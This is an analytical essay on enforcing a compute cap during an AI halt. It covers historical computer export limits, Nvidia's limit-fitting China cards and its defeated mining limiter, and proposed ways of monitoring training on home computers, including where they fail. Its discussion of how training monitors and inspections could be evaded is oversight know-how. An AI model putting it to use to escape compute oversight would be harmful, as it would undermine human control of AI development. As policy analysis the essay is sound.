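The research restrictions in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues are meant to stop chips from getting faster, but factories could keep making existing designs. Plan A does not try to stop all improvement in hardware and algorithms. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that doing so might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. The plan is instead meant to be completed within a decade or two, before small machines become dangerous.

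In the meantime, it would let data centres expand. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so AI would advance much faster if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version that banned new data centres and allowed more algorithmic progress. That version would make a collapse less dangerous, but home computers would become a problem sooner.

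In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant thought that heavy restrictions on the supply of chips could gain 15 to 30 years without trying to stop algorithmic progress. For MIRI's 10^24 ban to take that long to reach a home computer, the compute needed would have to fall by only 1.2- to 1.45-fold a year, well below the historical rate. Scarce compute would slow research somewhat, but probably not by that much.

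David Krueger, an AI researcher, wants to get rid of the factories as well. His *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) points out how few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan, the leader, depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, with optics from Zeiss in Germany. Under his plan, governments would buy out the companies, shut down much of their work and pay people to hand in unregistered chips, perhaps well above the market price. Krueger thinks that if this reversed a decade of progress in AI hardware, consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently.

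Gamers would lose more than that, because TSMC also makes the chips for many phones, laptops and gaming cards. One of Krueger's readers asked whether he meant to close the company entirely. Going back ten years would also do little to keep the limit from reaching home computers. Nvidia's RTX 5090 is about 24 times faster at training than its GTX 1080 from 2016, which does about 9 trillion operations per second. If the limit falls threefold a year, returning to the older card would delay its reaching home computers by less than three years, and only after the newer cards had disappeared.

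Kokotajlo thinks dismantling is a serious option, possibly better than Plan A, but he worries about secret projects. In the LessWrong discussion, he imagined a hidden project with 100,000 AI chips. Under Plan A, the legal projects would have far more compute and would stay ahead of it. If every legal project had stopped, the hidden one could improve its methods perhaps 10- to 100-fold over a decade and come within a few years of superintelligence while governments were still negotiating.

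Scher and colleagues think a data centre of 100,000 chips would be easy to find. But 10,000 H100s, running for a year at 40% utilisation, could do more than 10^26 FLOP, over a hundred times MIRI's limit. Kokotajlo's reply is therefore a good reason to destroy existing AI chips as well as the factories. It is a weaker reason to keep building, because the legal projects that stay ahead of a secret one are also moving towards superintelligence. The AI Futures Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its staff had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

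### Prices and old machines

Alexander describes the cost of permits to consumers as a brief tax that would hold demand at about its 2034 level until redesigned chips were ready. The size of the tax would depend on how fast demand would otherwise grow. If a 1% rise in price reduces sales by about 1%, and demand would otherwise grow 8% a year, holding sales level for three years would take a price rise of about 26%. Under the same assumption, if demand would otherwise double every year, prices would have to double every year too. Plan A also caps robots, and projects that a permit for one robot would cost around $200,000 in 2032.

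A halt to large AI projects could make computers cheaper at first. Fast Company Middle East's *AI data center boom squeezes consumer tech’s chip supply* reports that device makers are struggling to get processors and memory because data centres are taking so much of the supply. The head of the laptop maker Framework sees a lasting threat to personal computing, according to UC Today's *Framework CEO Warns the AI Boom Could Kill Personal Computing*. A halt would free up much of that supply, unless governments also closed the chip factories.

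Neither permits nor redesigned chips would affect computers people already own, and those computers last a long time. Nvidia's GTX 1060 came out in 2016 and was still the most common graphics card among users of the gaming service Steam in 2022. The RTX 3090, launched in 2020 at $1,499, was selling second-hand for around $1,580 in 2026. If new cards were worse at training, people who wanted to train models would have more reason to keep their old cards working.

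Suppose 100 million capable gaming computers exist when the redesigned chips go on sale, and the number still in use halves every five years. After 15 years, 12.5 million would be left, and someone with an efficient enough training method would need only one. A voluntary buyback at $1,000 per computer would cost up to $100 billion, and the people most interested in training AI would be the least likely to sell.

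## Government and industry speed limits that already reached consumer machines

A cap on the speed of home computers would have precedents. The American government has long restricted exports of fast computers, and in 1999 and again in 2023 a product made for home users was faster than the rules allowed. In 2021 Nvidia tried to make its gaming cards slow at one task. These cases give some idea of what happens when a speed limit applies to hardware that gets faster every year, though none of the limits was designed with a halt on AI in mind.

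### Export limits in the 1990s

Fast computers help engineers design weapons, simulate nuclear explosions and break codes, so American companies needed a licence to sell them to many countries. From 1991 the Commerce Department measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a revision of the rules, sets out the calculation. For a single processor it is

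MTOPS = R × (1/3 + W/96)

where R is the most calculations the processor can do per second, in millions, and W is the length of each number in bits. With 64-bit numbers the bracket equals one, so every calculation counts in full. With 32-bit numbers each one counts as two-thirds.

If a computer had several processors, the exporter added up their scores at a discount. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), cites manufacturers' estimates that eight Pentium III Xeon processors in one computer scored 8,983 MTOPS, seven times as much as one. But the 1994 rule excluded separate computers joined by a local network from this sum, which later became a serious gap.

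In early 1993 a company needed a licence to export any computer faster than 12.5 MTOPS, the speed of what Washington Monthly describes as a commonly available machine with an Intel 486 chip. That September the Clinton administration freed exports of computers up to 194 MTOPS, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). Five months later it raised the official threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS.

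From 1996, the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while countries such as Iran and Iraq could buy almost nothing. The disputes were mostly about tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Change announced | Tier 3 licence limit, military buyers | Tier 3 licence limit, civilian buyers | Rating of a chip or computer of the time |
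|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | Power Mac G4: 2,469 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | Pentium III Xeon, 550 MHz: about 1,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000–4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Pentium III: 930–2,630 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | – |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions to the speed limit since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase in it over eight years. That is about 2.4-fold a year. A limit on AI training would have to fall at a similar rate to keep up with better methods.

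### The Power Mac G4

In the autumn of 1999 Apple began selling the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer with a single processor. At 400 megahertz the chip scored 2,469 MTOPS, above the 2,000 limit for military buyers in tier 3. Intel's 733-megahertz Pentium III scored 1,710. The G4 had a unit that could apply one instruction to four numbers at once, and the formula counted all four. AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon, another chip for home computers, exceeded the limit at 2,130.

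Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* recounts that Apple head Steve Jobs announced the G4 computer was "so fast that it is classified as a supercomputer" by the government. He added that there were more than 50 countries to which Apple couldn't export it, and the company ran an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks.

This was good marketing but a somewhat loose account of the rules. Civilian buyers in tier 3 could have computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and the government had just raised that limit to 12,300. But a 1997 law also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling anyone in tier 3 a computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and to wait ten days in case an agency objected. This was a modest burden for a company selling one supercomputer to a weather service, but a shop selling desktop computers could hardly do it for every customer. Apple could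 not sell the G4 in those countries until January, according to a computer-industry group's testimony in *Statement of Dan Hoydysh* (2000). IBM had similar trouble with a new line of Aptiva home computers.

The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (July 1999) predicted that companies would sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS by the end of that year or early in the next. The President announced a higher notification level of 6,500 MTOPS at the same time, but the law gave Congress six months to review the change. Hoydysh complained that Congress allowed itself only 30 days to review the removal of an item from the munitions list, which covers missiles and tanks. In May 2000 the House voted 415 to 8 to shorten the wait for computers to 60 days.

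A six-month delay in raising a limit costs manufacturers some sales, but during a halt, a six-month delay in lowering it would leave people free to train models that regulators already consider too capable. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 1.7 in six months. The Director-General's emergency power in MIRI's draft treaty would avoid the initial delay.

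### Why the limits kept rising

GAO explains that the government raised the limits because it judged that computers in the newly released range were too widely available for anyone to control. The President's 1999 report to Congress still concluded that computers at every speed had significant military uses, including some below the existing limits. It listed advanced aircraft design, submarine detection and radar among the uses of the machines the government was about to release.

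For ordinary processors the argument was simple. The Department of Commerce (1999) raised the limit for separately sold chips from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS that July because such chips were small, easy to carry and "used in almost every personal and business computer". For larger machines the government relied on a 1995 study from Stanford University. It listed six things that make a computer hard to control:

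- its power
- how easily an owner can upgrade it
- its physical size
- how many units manufacturers sell
- whether they sell directly or through resellers
- the price of the cheapest version

The study argued that a computer model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it goes on open sale, partly because owners then replace their machines and the manufacturer loses track of the old ones.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the study for offering no evidence for its conclusion and not estimating what control would cost. The study gave a range of 200 to several thousand for the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult. GAO also found that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, because American companies dominated the market and their few competitors faced similar export rules.

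The case for later increases was weaker still. By January 2001 the tier 3 limit was 85,000 MTOPS, while the Pentium III in a typical personal computer ran at between 930 and 2,630, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. The limit was at least 32 times the speed of a typical home computer. Demand for increases now came from business servers with several processors and the companies that sold them. The 2002 increase followed a letter from the industry group that Hoydysh had represented. Officials justified it by predicting that ten named companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. When GAO contacted the companies, only one was making such a server.

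In the early 1990s and in 1999, governments raised the licence limits largely because home computers had caught up with them. Later increases came because manufacturers wanted to sell faster servers abroad, and the government mostly accepted their forecasts of how fast new machines would be. In both periods, the pressure was to raise the limit. A government that tried to lower a limit on home computers would face opposition from the same manufacturers and from their customers.

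Even the Stanford study's most generous figure for how many units governments can track, several thousand, is tiny compared with the number of gaming cards in use. If officials had applied the study's reasoning to home computers, they would have exempted the machines for being common. A halt would instead have to restrict machines based on what they can do, however many people own them.

### Clusters and the limits of counting speed

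The gap left for networked computers widened as networks improved. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters with a combined rating of about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Linking them added only 10 to 30% to the cost of the computers, and one such cluster was running at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. GAO therefore called the control system ineffective.

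Clusters were imperfect substitutes for single high-performance computers because they were harder to operate than to build, and some problems don't divide neatly among many machines. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. AI training over the internet has the same drawbacks. MIRI's draft counts networked chips as one cluster so that networking them doesn't evade the limit, but inspectors would still have to find the chips.

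By then, MTOPS had also become a poor measure. It ignored how fast a processor could fetch data from memory, and a group of experts had found in 1997 that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) notes that the government had replaced MTOPS by 2006 with a unit called weighted teraflops. Any speed limit on AI hardware would probably need similar revisions, because chip designers keep finding ways to do useful work that the existing formula doesn't count.

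In 2000, government and industry experts suggested to GAO several replacements for the speed limit. One was to track exported computers remotely. Critics doubted that buyers would tolerate this, and pointed out that a monitoring device could not show what a computer was being used for and that an unsupervised owner could tamper with it. Sandia National Laboratory suggested tying the limit to sales. Once a manufacturer had sold perhaps 100 or 500 computers of a given type at home, it would be able to export that type freely to most countries.

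Sandia's idea would have turned the previous decade's practice into a formula by loosening the limit automatically as a product became popular. No government tried keeping the limit fixed, but even a fixed limit would have reached consumers as hardware got faster. By the 1994 formula, ignoring the discount for multiple processors, the graphics circuits in an RTX 5090 would score about 70 million MTOPS, which is 35,000 times the limit that the G4 exceeded. Every smartphone now sold would also be over that limit.

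### How a gaming card became a controlled export

The limits in American controls on AI chips have been closer to fixed. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that were very fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with data-centre chips for China that had slower links. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Commerce Department removed the test for link speed in October 2023 because Nvidia had designed around it. Gaming cards had never had links that fast, so the test had also kept them outside the restrictions.

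The 2023 rule uses two measures:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

performance density = total processing performance / chip area in square millimetres

The official definition of total processing performance counts each combined multiplication and addition as one step and doubles the total. Chipmakers' published speeds already count each pair as two operations, so they don't need doubling. The definition then multiplies the speed by the number of bits in each number, which makes the score nearly the same for different number formats. Nvidia's RTX 4090, its best gaming card at the time, does about 330 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 661 trillion on 8-bit ones, so it scores 5,285 either way. An H100 scores about 15,800.

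According to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), the strictest controls apply to chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 or more. The density test is meant to stop buyers from building a supercomputer out of many small, efficient chips. Milder controls cover somewhat weaker chips. The law-firm summary *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes an exemption for chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. A gaming card therefore only has to score below 4,800 to be exempt, and the RTX 4090 scored 10% above that limit.

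Mui's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China* quotes NVIDIA's statement on the new licensing requirements, which lists the RTX 4090 alongside the H100. The requirements covered sales to China and several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. The hardware journalist Jarred Walton reports that they took effect for the RTX 4090 on 17 November 2023, about a year after the card went on sale.

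A score of 4,800 corresponds to about 0.3 H100-equivalents, the speed of the fairly fast home computer in the earlier examples. The United States therefore already has a speed limit at roughly the level of a good gaming PC. The official score slightly overstates how gaming cards compare with an H100 in training, because it is based on the cards' fastest arithmetic. In the more precise arithmetic normally used for training, an RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's speed.

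When a consumer card passed this limit, the government tightened the rule instead of raising the limit as it had in the 1990s, and accepted that Chinese gamers would lose access to the best card. That was politically much easier than restricting Americans, who could still buy an RTX 4090, use it as they liked and resell it within the country. The rule applies when somebody sends a chip across a border. People in China who already owned the card kept it, and nobody had to register one.

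If the limit stays at 4,800, it will gradually cover cheaper cards. The RTX 5080, Nvidia's second-best gaming card of early 2025, scores about 3,600 by Nvidia's specifications. If cards in that class improve by 11% a year, as the top ones recently have, one will cross the limit a little under three years after the 5080's launch.

### Cards built to fit the limit

Nvidia soon designed gaming cards for China that scored just under 4,800. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* gives the figures for the RTX 4090 and 4090D, and the scores for the 5090 series follow from the speeds Nvidia advertises.

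| Card | Total processing performance | Compared with 4,800 | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 10% over | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090D (China) | 4,707 | 2% under | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | About 6,700 | 40% over | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090D (China) | About 4,750 | 1% under | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090D V2 (China) | About 4,750 | 1% under | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

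For the 4090D, Nvidia switched off 56 of the card's 512 matrix units and a matching share of its ordinary graphics circuits, which lowered the score by 11%. Tom's Hardware reports that the card was about 10% slower than the original at AI work and 5% slower in games. It also reports that Nvidia never fully locked the card, so owners could run it above its factory speed and match a 4090. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* confirms that the card stayed legal to export because it was under the limit as sold.

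The 4090D also depended on the exemption for gaming cards. Its chip measures about 609 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 7.7, well above the 5.92 at which the strictest controls begin. Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell the same chip for data centres.

The 5090D, released in January 2025, has the same number of graphics circuits and the same memory as the RTX 5090, but Nvidia cut its AI speed by 29%. Chipmakers can evidently slow down AI arithmetic while leaving most of a card's gaming hardware alone, which is encouraging for proposals to redesign consumer chips. However, the 5090D slows down running a model as well as training one. The V2 version, released in August 2025, has a quarter less memory, and that memory is a quarter slower. It came out a few months after the United States began requiring licences for some chips with fast memory.

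These reductions would make little difference under a falling limit. If the limit falls threefold a year, a card that is 11% slower stays below it for only about five weeks longer. The 5090D's larger cut adds not quite four months. Nvidia had no reason to cut deeper, because a company that faces a fixed limit will sell the fastest product the limit allows. If the limit fell every year, the company would need a new design every year, and the cards it had already sold would end up above the limit. Export law doesn't have this problem because it doesn't apply to a card once a customer legally owns it at home.

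American policy has since moved in more than one direction. In January 2026 the Trump administration adopted conditions as part of a plan to sell some AI chips to China. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists several of them. Chipmakers must check who their customers are, much as banks do, and show that those customers check their own customers. They must certify that the chips will be physically secure and that customers have promised not to disclose the parameters of models trained on them without informing the American government. An independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no faster than the seller reports.

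Scott Alexander cites these conditions to show that strict chip regulation already exists and that hardly anyone noticed it. He is right about companies that buy chips by the thousand, but most of the conditions would be hard to extend to home users because a chipmaker can't vouch for the security of millions of homes. The laboratory test is an exception because it takes place before anyone buys the product. A government could use the same test to enforce a speed cap on consumer cards.

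### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's attempt to restrict what people did with their gaming cards began as a commercial decision. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards to run a particular calculation repeatedly for payment, and gamers could not find cards in shops. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced a mining limit on the RTX 3060, due on 25 February. The card's driver, the software that lets a computer use it, would look for specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining rate by about 50%. Games would run at full speed. Nvidia also introduced a separate line of cards for miners, called CMP.

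TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* reports that one of Nvidia's public-relations directors said the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another through a "secure handshake" that prevented anyone from removing the limiter. Within weeks, TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* described cards mining at close to full speed. Nvidia reinstated the limiter later that year, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, but miners defeated it within about a year of the card's launch.

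The limiter had several advantages that a limit on AI training would lack. Ethereum mining used a single public algorithm, and a miner who changed it would have earned nothing, so Nvidia knew exactly what to look for. People who train AI models change their methods all the time, and training uses largely the same arithmetic as running a model. Nvidia also controlled the chip, the firmware and the driver, and it offered miners another product to buy. In its announcement, Nvidia said that its chips are programmable and that users constantly discover new applications for them, including deep learning.

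Miners, however, had an unusually strong motive, because each card they unlocked immediately earned them more money. There were also a great many miners, and far fewer people would want to train a forbidden model at home. But once someone finds a way to remove a limiter, the method can spread to everyone, so the number of people who try matters less than whether any of them succeeds.

A limiter that can be bypassed could still hinder someone trying to pool home computers in secret, because most owners would never bother to remove it. It would do little to stop a determined owner who needed only one computer.

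The contest over mining ended in September 2022, when Ethereum's developers changed the currency's design so that it no longer needed mining. Graphics cards returned to their ordinary uses because mining was no longer profitable, and the limiter had little to do with it.

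## What monitoring personal computers would involve

Export rules and speed caps apply to a computer before its owner takes it home. If a falling limit reached home computers anyway, governments would have to find out what people were doing with them. The most detailed designs for monitoring AI training cover only data centres, partly to avoid monitoring people's own computers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to verify training on AI chips, but leaves out home computers because policing how people use them would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

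A data-centre scheme has far fewer places to watch than one covering personal computers. Shavit assumes 10 million AI chips worldwide, which would fill 1,000 buildings at 10,000 chips each. By contrast, about 1.6 billion PCs run Windows every month, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 1.6 billion devices* (2026). TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Installed Base Forecast by Operating Systems for 88 Countries* put the number of smartphones in use in 2025 at 4.7 billion. Sony alone had sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5 consoles by late 2025.

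Only the faster machines would need monitoring at first. Wccftech's *Sluggish PC Segment Sees Discrete GPUs Decline By 0.6%* (2026) gives a forecast of 183 million graphics cards in use by 2029, not counting gaming laptops. In *Q4’25 PC GPU shipments decreased by -1.3% from last quarter*, Peddie expects a quarter of all PCs to have a separate graphics chip. A quarter of today's Windows machines would be about 400 million.

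### Registering owners

The mildest measure would be a register of graphics cards. Shops would record each buyer's name and the card's serial number, and owners would report when they sold or scrapped the card. Governments would learn who was able to train a model, but not whether anyone had done so.

The register would miss computers that people already owned, unless the owners registered them voluntarily. Shavit describes the same gap for data-centre chips. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of these chips by 2023, and governments may be unable to locate some of them. To keep a register of home computers up to date, people would also have to report private sales. If the register leaked, burglars could use it to find homes with expensive hardware.

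### Locks and attestation

Phones already contain much of the hardware for a stricter method. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre explains that most modern phones and some laptops have protected circuits that block unapproved operating software from being installed. Such a circuit can also sign a report of what the device is running so that a remote server can check it, a process called attestation. Aguirre suggests using similar features in AI chips to confirm their location, to license a fixed amount of computation at a time, or to prove which code and data went into a model.

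People who mostly play games would not be much inconvenienced if expensive graphics hardware could run only approved code. Some supporters of a halt think this would cause little inconvenience in general, since iPhones and game consoles already work that way. But anyone who finds a locked phone too restrictive can still buy an ordinary PC, and a legal requirement for all fast computers would remove that option.

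A PC with ordinary programming tools can run whatever its owner writes, so approving the operating system alone would not prevent training. An authority would have to approve every program that made heavy use of the graphics card, including programs people wrote for themselves. The authority would then know what software people used and could refuse to approve programs for reasons unrelated to AI training.

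Attestation doesn't have to identify the owner. Direct anonymous attestation, which has been part of the standard for PC security chips since the 2000s, lets a chip prove that it is genuine and running approved software without revealing which chip it is. This works well if failing the check has an automatic consequence, such as a slower graphics card. It is less useful to an agency that wants to find the person responsible, and it doesn't help anyone decide which programs to approve.

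Aguirre says these protections have generally proved quite secure. But phone makers designed them largely to keep out thieves and hackers, whereas a training limit would have to hold against the owner, who has the device at home for years. According to Shavit, hardware-security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. He therefore wants inspectors to examine a sample of chips for physical damage, which would be much harder in private homes.

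### Inspecting what a computer is doing

Shavit's own method records traces of training. At random moments, about once every ten days in his example, a chip's firmware would pause the chip and copy the part of the model in its memory. It would then store a hash of that copy, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the original. The owner would later have to produce a record of the training data, settings and intermediate versions that led to a model with that fingerprint. Shavit hopes that inspectors could check this record without seeing a company's confidential data.

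The memory of a home graphics card also holds what is on the screen, which might be an email or a bank statement. A fingerprint of the memory would not reveal this by itself. But if an inspector asked about a fingerprint that matched no known model, the owner could explain it only by showing what had been in memory. People would also have to keep detailed records of every model they trained, including those students trained for homework.

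The firmware would also need to detect when a chip is being used to train AI. Shavit finds "no straightforward way" to tell training from other demanding work, such as climate modelling, even on data-centre chips. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips and encourage companies to allow monitoring of more of the others. A company might agree in order to prove that it obeys the rules, but most home users would have no such reason.

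Training uses much the same arithmetic as running a model or rendering a film. A monitor could probably still recognise it in widely used software, because a training program repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers and stores extra data for each one. It would be less reliable with unfamiliar programs, and these might well include programs that use a new training method.

The monitor would have to measure training as well as recognise it, because small runs would remain legal. It would have to add up the operations in each run, perhaps over a year of interruptions and restarts, and combine the totals from any computers working together.

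### Doctorow's argument

The writer Cory Doctorow (2011) thought this kind of problem had no good solution. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' conference, he argued that lawmakers wrongly treat programs as features that can be removed. A government can ban hands-free phones from cars and still have cars, but nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except a forbidden one.

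The nearest substitute, he said, is "a computer with spyware". It can still run any program, but it also contains hidden software that watches for the forbidden one and that the owner can't remove. His example was Sony, which put such software on 6 million music CDs. The software stopped other programs from reading the songs and hid itself from the computer's owner.

Locks on phones and consoles have kept most owners from running unapproved software, so Doctorow went too far in predicting that bans on particular programs would be wholly ineffective. Stopping most owners is enough to protect a company's sales, but a training limit has to meet a higher standard if one successful run could be dangerous. His argument about spyware has held up better, because a monitor that owners could switch off would not stop anyone who intended to break the rules.

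Limiting the amount of arithmetic would avoid the need to judge programs. A meter on the chip could count operations, without recording their purpose, and slow the chip down once the owner had used up a yearly allowance. The meter would reveal little except how heavily someone used the computer, so it would not show whether several computers, each within its allowance, were training one model together.

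A meter would work only while the allowance was well above normal use. The fairly fast home computer in the earlier examples can do just under 4 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Someone who played games on it for four hours a day, keeping the chip as busy as training would, would use a sixth of that, about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. If the limit fell to a third of its level each year, it would drop from the computer's full capacity to the gamer's use in about 20 months. The meter would then have to distinguish games from training, or gamers would run out of allowance before the year ended.

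In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj describes spending many months looking for ways to block only the riskiest uses of AI chips while preserving privacy and freedom for nearly everything else. thedavidsj, who played a leading part in advising the American government on AI chip export controls, concluded that there were "probably none to be found".

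The essay contrasts AI chips with uranium. Governments can track the uranium in a power station without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity, but a chip is itself the general-purpose tool. The author still supports some export controls and checks on customers.

The essay does not list the methods its author tried, so the failed search is only moderate evidence that no method exists. Some supporters of a halt expect that engineers would have decades to develop private, verifiable hardware before home computers became dangerous. Shavit, too, presents his design as a set of open problems, and says its guarantees might have to be weaker if nobody can solve those problems. But both he and thedavidsj were considering AI chips, and home computers do more varied work under much less supervision.

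### Power use and network traffic

Governments could also check for signs of AI training without entering homes. Electricity companies would supply meter readings, and internet providers would supply records of the amount, timing and destination of traffic.

A long training run uses a noticeable amount of power. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, so running one at full power for a year would use about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, nearly half of what an average American home uses. But an electric car can use almost as much, and a whole-house reading doesn't show which device used the power. Detailed readings do reveal when people get up, go out and go on holiday.

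Network traffic could help investigators find groups of computers that exchange updates to train a model together. Encryption would hide the content of the updates but not their size or timing. From a single house, the updates might look like online backups or game downloads, so an investigator would have to compare traffic from many households, and would see which online services each one used. A computer training a model alone may send nothing over the internet.

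### Physical inspection

An inspector with access to a computer could look for training software, data and partly trained models, and check whether anyone had tampered with the chip. The visit would also expose the owner's home and possibly every private file on the machine. If the owner had deleted the model, the inspector might find nothing, unless the chip kept logs like those Shavit proposes.

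Inspectors don't need to examine every chip to find a large training run. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one chip that took part, they need roughly

inspections = 2.3 × C / n

where C is the number of chips in the world and n is the number used in the run. This assumes that n is a small part of C but not a very small number, and that each chip kept a record of its part in the run.

Shavit uses a fuller version of this formula to estimate how many inspections it would take to detect a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. Assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he gets about 232,000 inspections a year, which 232 inspectors could do if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

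A run of 10^24 FLOP, the level of MIRI's ban, would use a tenth as many chips, so finding it would take about 2,300 inspectors. Every further threefold cut in the limit would roughly triple the number of inspectors needed. Shavit notes that faster chips and better algorithms would also require more inspections.

Once a single home computer can complete a forbidden run, sampling no longer saves any work. For a 90% chance of finding that computer, inspectors would have to examine 90% of the computers that could have done it. With 183 million graphics cards in use, that means about 165 million inspections. At Shavit's pace, doing that many each year would take 165,000 inspectors, nearly 600 times as many as the nuclear agency had. That pace is optimistic for home visits, because he expects inspectors to work faster when owners bring the chips to a central site.

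It would be more practical to inspect only the computers that another method had flagged. The number of visits would then depend on how often that method made mistakes.

### A 0.1% false-alarm rate

Suppose a monitor checks a billion devices once and wrongly flags 0.1% of those that are not breaking the rules. Suppose also that 1,000 people are training forbidden models and that the monitor detects 90% of them. It would raise 900 correct alarms and about 1,000,000 false ones. The share of alarms that were correct would be

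900 / (900 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.09%

Investigators would have to follow up about 1,100 alarms for each real violation they found, and 100 violators would still go undetected. The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 1.1 million for half of the alarms to be correct. The 0.1% false-alarm rate is an assumption, since no one has built such a monitor for home computers.

Investigators could reduce the number of false alarms to 183,000 by checking only the 183 million computers with graphics cards. A second test with the same error rate would cut this to 183 if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, but they would probably be related. For example, an animator who renders films every night might fail both tests, and fail them again the next month. Investigators could record that the animator was harmless, but they would then need a way to detect whether the computer's use had changed.

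### Scanning for illegal images

The closest comparison is software that searches people's own devices for images of child sexual abuse. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The phone would compare a fingerprint of each photo with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, and Apple's staff would review an account only after about 30 matches. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

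Security researchers objected that governments could demand that Apple add other images to the list. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. Apple's low estimate of the error rate depended on searching for copies of particular images and requiring many matches. A training monitor could keep a similar list of known programs, but it would also have to recognise programs that nobody had seen before.

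The European Union has been debating a wider version since 2022. The European Commission's original proposal, which critics call Chat Control, covered messages with end-to-end encryption. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read these messages, so a service normally has to scan them on one of those devices. In November 2025, EU governments dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages from their negotiating position (Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*).

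In July 2026 the EU extended a temporary law that lets companies scan messages voluntarily. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt. The negotiators of a permanent law had also provisionally excluded encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

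That exclusion is now in doubt. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which is chairing the talks for EU governments, to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warns that this could allow scanning on people's devices. Negotiators were due to finish on 8 December 2026 but had not settled several important points by 2 December. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists had signed an open letter against the plans.

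The governments also disagree about what companies may search for. At least nine want to include new abuse images and adults' attempts to groom children, while some others would allow searches only for known images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection organisation, says that the technology for matching known images is effective and protects privacy. Software can find known images by checking a list, but it has to classify new images and grooming by their content. Detecting an unfamiliar training program poses the same difficulty, and the monitoring software would have to track everything a computer did, not just the messages or photos its owner sent.

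## What the 1990s fight over encryption shows

WhatsApp and Signal can offer strong encryption worldwide partly because the United States stopped restricting most exports of it in 2000. For about fifty years before that, American companies needed permission to sell it abroad. By the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could run encryption that intelligence agencies would struggle to break, and officials spent the decade trying to stop it from spreading. Their effort is the closest there has been to a test of whether a government can control what people compute on their own machines.

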